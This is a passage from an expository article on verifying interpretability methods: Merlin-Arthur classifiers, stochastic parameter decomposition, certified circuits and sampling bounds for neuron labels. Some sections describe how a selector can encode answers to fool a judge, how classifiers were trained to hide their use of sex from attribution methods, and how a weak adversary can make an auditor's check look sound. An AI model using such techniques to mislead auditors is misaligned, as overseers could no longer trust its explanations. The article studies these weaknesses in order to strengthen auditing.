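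Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six images each show a different one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second wherever it can. This strategy fails only on the two images that show six objects, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears in one image of each class, so its precision is 1/2.

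κ measures this imbalance. Among the images that contain any fish, a particular fish appears in one out of six in the first class and in one out of one in the second, a ratio of 6. Roughly speaking, κ is the largest average ratio of this kind over all possible groups of features. With κ = 6 the bound is 0.36, safely below the true precision. Someone who assumed κ = 1 would have claimed at least 0.71, which is false.

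A second theorem avoids κ by restricting the data. If Arthur fails on only a small share of inputs against an ideal Morgana, Merlin's features determine the class completely on the remaining inputs. If one of Merlin's features from a remaining input also occurred in a remaining input of the other class, Morgana could show it there and mislead Arthur, so that input would have been excluded. In the example, the remaining inputs are the twelve images with a single object, so the theorem gives no guarantee about how informative a fish is once the crowded images are included.

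Nobody can compute κ for realistic data. It is at most the number of possible selections per input, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels may be a selection. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that when a group of features with a high κ exists, Merlin will have difficulty finding it. The group would also have to work on test images, not only on the training set. Both arguments are plausible, but neither quantifies κ.

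### What a trained adversary costs

An ideal Morgana tries every selection, which is feasible for a census dataset with 14 features (3,432 possible sets of seven) but not for images. A practical Morgana is either an optimiser or a trained network and will miss some misleading selections. The number α corrects for this by comparing how often Morgana misleads Arthur with how often Merlin convinces it, counting only inputs that contain one of Merlin's successful features. Morgana therefore does not have to find anything that Merlin could not.

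If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin on those inputs, the measured soundness error has to be multiplied by ten, which lowers the guaranteed precision in the table above from 0.90 to 0.61. The larger problem is that α is unknown. Measuring it requires knowing which inputs contain a misleading feature, but finding those inputs is Morgana's task, and the trained Morgana may be failing at it. A low error rate could therefore result from a weak Morgana rather than a sound Arthur.

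Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each image in the first class has k nonzero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each of these images has a partner in the second class that contains the same k pixels among many other nonzero pixels. Merlin shows the k pixels for the first class and k + 1 arbitrary nonzero pixels for the second, and Arthur checks the sum or the count. Arthur is always right, although the k pixels occur equally often in both classes. To fool him, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s in an image from the second class, which is an NP-hard problem. Merlin doesn't have to solve it, because images in the first class contain no other nonzero pixels.

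An auditor should therefore use a Morgana at least as powerful as the company's Merlin. This makes a large α more likely but does not guarantee it, because one selector's problem can be much harder than the other's even when both run the same algorithm, as the pixel example shows.

### Experiments on census records and digits

In one experiment, Arthur had to identify men in census records that included sex as a feature. Merlin could show Arthur one feature and received a penalty for showing sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred sex from which feature Merlin showed.

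The researchers then trained for soundness of at least 90 per cent. With the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing the sex feature. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin hid it, but completeness fell to 45 per cent, close to chance. So the opponent removed the benefit of the code, as the theory predicts.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to hide their use of sex from six standard attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. Each classifier was still over 98 per cent accurate. A classifier without access to sex reached 75 per cent, so the networks were clearly using it, but the attributions did not highlight it strongly.

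These census results exclude two features, marital status and relationship, that correlate strongly with sex. When the researchers included them, Merlin could hide sex and still reach 71 per cent completeness, mainly by showing the relationship feature. The theory allows this because that feature is informative about sex, so an adversarial test that can expose a code does not rule out a proxy. Arthur does rely on the proxy here, since it receives nothing else, but the explanation would be wrong if the goal were to explain another model that used sex directly.

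A second experiment checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4. For each selection, the researchers searched the data for other images containing the same pixels and counted how many belonged to the same class. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound, computed on the assumption that κ and α did not weaken it, was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the classes.

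This supports the assumption for these digits, though large selections are a weak test of it, because a large enough set of pixels may occur only in the image it came from, which makes its measured precision 1 by definition. The bound was pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because Morgana could search each test image directly while Merlin had to apply what it had learned in training.

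The training algorithm also gives both selectors the correct label. Completeness therefore measures whether Arthur can recognise the right class with help from a selector that was given that class, which is easier than classifying a new input unaided.

### Opponents that do not give this guarantee

Yu and colleagues' third network tries to predict the label from whatever the selector leaves out. Wäldchen and colleagues use four invented film reviews to show that a selector can defeat it with a code. The same can be done with three bits, where the label is x1 XOR x2 and x3 has no effect on it. The selector always shows x1, and adds x3 exactly when x2 = 1. The predictor can work out the label from x1 and whether x3 is shown, while the third network can recover at most x2, which alone gives no information about the label. Morgana easily defeats this code by showing x3 when x2 = 0 or hiding it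 when x2 = 1.

Debate, another proposal with two opposing selectors, has a different gap because the classifier sees both selections together. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, such as (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) and (5, 4) in the other, so that each number occurs once in each class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the largest pair consistent with what it sees. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3, and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4) over (3, 2). If Morgana also shows the 4, that confirms the answer. Arthur is always right, although no single number reveals the class. The Merlin-Arthur guarantee requires Arthur to judge Morgana's selection without seeing Merlin's.

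### Removing weight components in any combination

The same reasoning applies inside a network, where an opponent can choose what happens to the parts that an explanation leaves out. In 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed stochastic parameter decomposition, which explains a network through its weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ,

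each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. A trained function then gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. To test these values, the method reruns the network with each component multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, and one with importance 0 can have any strength. Training penalises changes in the output and also the total importance, so the method looks for the fewest components that must stay.

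The importance function resembles a selector because its choice of components depends on the computation. It could therefore encode the answer in that choice, with one component that always writes "yes", another that always writes "no", and only the correct one marked as important. But the test sometimes leaves the other component switched on, which changes the output. The green-violet code fails in a similar way, except that Morgana exposes it instead of random numbers.

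Varying the components separately also detects components that cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 5z to the output and another, in a different layer, subtracts it. Switching both off leaves the output unchanged, so an explanation that omits them could pass a test that removes all the unimportant components at once. When their strengths vary randomly and independently, the average squared error is 25z²/6, and the method has to mark them as important.

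Random strengths can miss rarer failures. Suppose twenty components are labeled unimportant, but ten of them each add 1 to the input of a later hidden unit and the other ten each subtract 1. The unit outputs max(0, s − 5), where s is the total. With all twenty on or all twenty off, s is 0 and so is the output. Random strengths give s above 5 only about 3 times in 100,000, so 10,000 trials would have roughly a one in four chance of exposing the problem. An ideal adversary would switch on the ten that add and switch off the ten that subtract, which gives s = 10 and an output of 5.

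A practical adversary might still miss it. If it follows the gradient of the output from a random start, it will usually begin where the unit is inactive and small changes have no effect. Adversarial removal therefore provides a proof only if the adversary searches exhaustively, as with Morgana.

It is also debatable whether the explanation should fail this test. If no input turns those ten components on while the other ten are off, the unit played no part in the original output. An ideal adversary would force the explanation to include components because of the network's behavior in states it never reaches. Random removal makes this less likely, but it also detects fewer components whose interactions matter.

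### Certified circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the adversary with a verifier. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons or filters that reproduce its output when the remaining parts have replacement values. They certify two properties, each up to a chosen tolerance:

- *Input robustness* means that the circuit matches the network on every input in small neighbourhoods around some sample images. The removed parts keep one fixed value, such as zero.
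- *Patching robustness* means that the circuit matches the network on the sample images themselves, whatever values the removed parts take, provided that some input in a chosen region produces all those values together.

To prove either, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. In the experiments, the certificate covers only the score of the correct class, so a circuit could keep that score and still rank another class first.

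The table gives results for input robustness. Each circuit explains three images, usually of one class. The baseline checks the match only on those images. The fourth column shows how many of the baseline's circuits the verifier found to hold throughout the neighbourhoods.

| Task | Parts in the network | Baseline circuit | Baseline circuits that hold | Certified circuit | Minutes to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
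| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 |
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so most baseline circuits failed because they were missing a few parts. But the networks are tiny, and the one for digits has only 10,479 parameters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

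In the test of patching robustness, circuits found using zeros or average values as replacements were robust 33 to 63 per cent of the time. The certified circuit for photographs explains very little because it kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. The baseline that used zeros kept almost as many, so the circuit's size probably reflects the experiment's settings, such as the tolerance, more than the certificate.

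A certificate over a small region has the same weakness as an input explanation over a small neighbourhood. If the replacement values come from inputs close to the original image, an essential filter's output may hardly change, so a circuit that omits the filter can still be certified.

### Which parts a certificate can leave out

An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how much a circuit test depends on the replacement values. A network computes six values from two bits: v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = 0. Its output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x2. The table extends their example to three kinds of replacement. A circuit passes if it gives the correct output for every input and every allowed replacement.

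| Circuit | Zeros | Values from one other input | Any mix of possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | passes | passes | fails |
| v1, v2 | fails | fails | fails |
| v2, v4 | passes | passes | fails |
| v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | passes | passes | passes |

The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no parts, yet both pass the first two tests on every input. Neither is clearly spurious, because one can say either that v1 supplies the answer while the rest cancel, or that v2 and v4 supply it while v1, v3 and v5 cancel. The certificate establishes that each circuit is sufficient, but it doesn't establish that the network computes its answer that way.

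Remove-and-verify also fails on this example. Removing any one of the first five parts changes the output, so a method that tries removing one part at a time keeps all five and never finds {v1}. Removing one at a time works for input features because adding features to a sufficient explanation keeps it sufficient. Circuits lack this property, since {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds again under three conditions. The circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the region that supplies the replacement values must include the input neighbourhoods, and any mix of values from different inputs in that region must also arise from a single input there. Removing parts one at a time then gives a circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. But the mixing condition fails here because v2 and v3 are always equal, and it will fail in most trained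 networks because later layers depend on earlier ones. One could instead test every mix directly, as in the last column, which amounts to removing parts in any combination, but then no circuit with fewer than all five parts would pass.

Their lower bound on circuit size depends on the same condition. They collect small sets of parts whose removal breaks the network, then compute the fewest parts needed to include at least one from each set. In experiments on digits, some circuits had this size, which would make them the smallest possible. In the XOR network with zeros as replacements, however, the calculation gives a lower bound of five parts, although {v1} alone passes.

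### Labels for single neurons

Other methods label a single neuron with the concept it responds to, such as "cat" or "lung opacity". They run the network on a set of probing images, compare the neuron's activity with each concept on a list, and choose the concept with the highest similarity. This similarity is the objective, and it is estimated from a sample of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds the sampling error.

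Suppose similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With n independently drawn images and a list of |C| concepts, every estimate is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the loss is at most 0.046.

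Other measures need more data. For AUROC, the bound grows as a concept becomes rarer. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, r rises to 0.73 in the same example, and getting it back to 0.023 would take about ten million images. Yan and colleagues suggest considering these data requirements when choosing a measure. In their simulations, accuracy converged fastest.

Fast convergence is a poor reason to choose accuracy for a rare concept, because even a precise estimate of accuracy can give almost no information about what the neuron detects. In one of their simulated cases, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of images and the concept is present on 0.1 per cent. The accuracy is 95.1 per cent, although the concept is present in fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate the neuron. A concept that never occurred would score 95 per cent.

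To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resample the probing images 100 times, choose a concept each time, and report the fewest top concepts that together account for at least 95 runs. They give a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof treats the runs as independent repetitions of the experiment, but they all resample the same images. If those images happen to favour the wrong concept by a wide margin, nearly every run will choose it.

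The guarantee also assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by some margin Δ. When similarity is measured by accuracy, the chance of error in one run is at most 2|C|e^(−nΔ²/2). With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a margin of 0.05, this bound is below 1 per cent. If the margin is only 0.01, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 5 per cent would take about 212,000 images.

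If two concepts always occur together, the margin is zero and no number of images will help. Yan and colleagues warn of a neuron that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings on the X-ray. If every X-ray with opacity carries the markings and no other X-ray does, both concepts have exactly the same similarity to the neuron, so Yan and colleagues' bound holds equally for the right and wrong labels. Telling the concepts apart requires X-rays that show one without the other.
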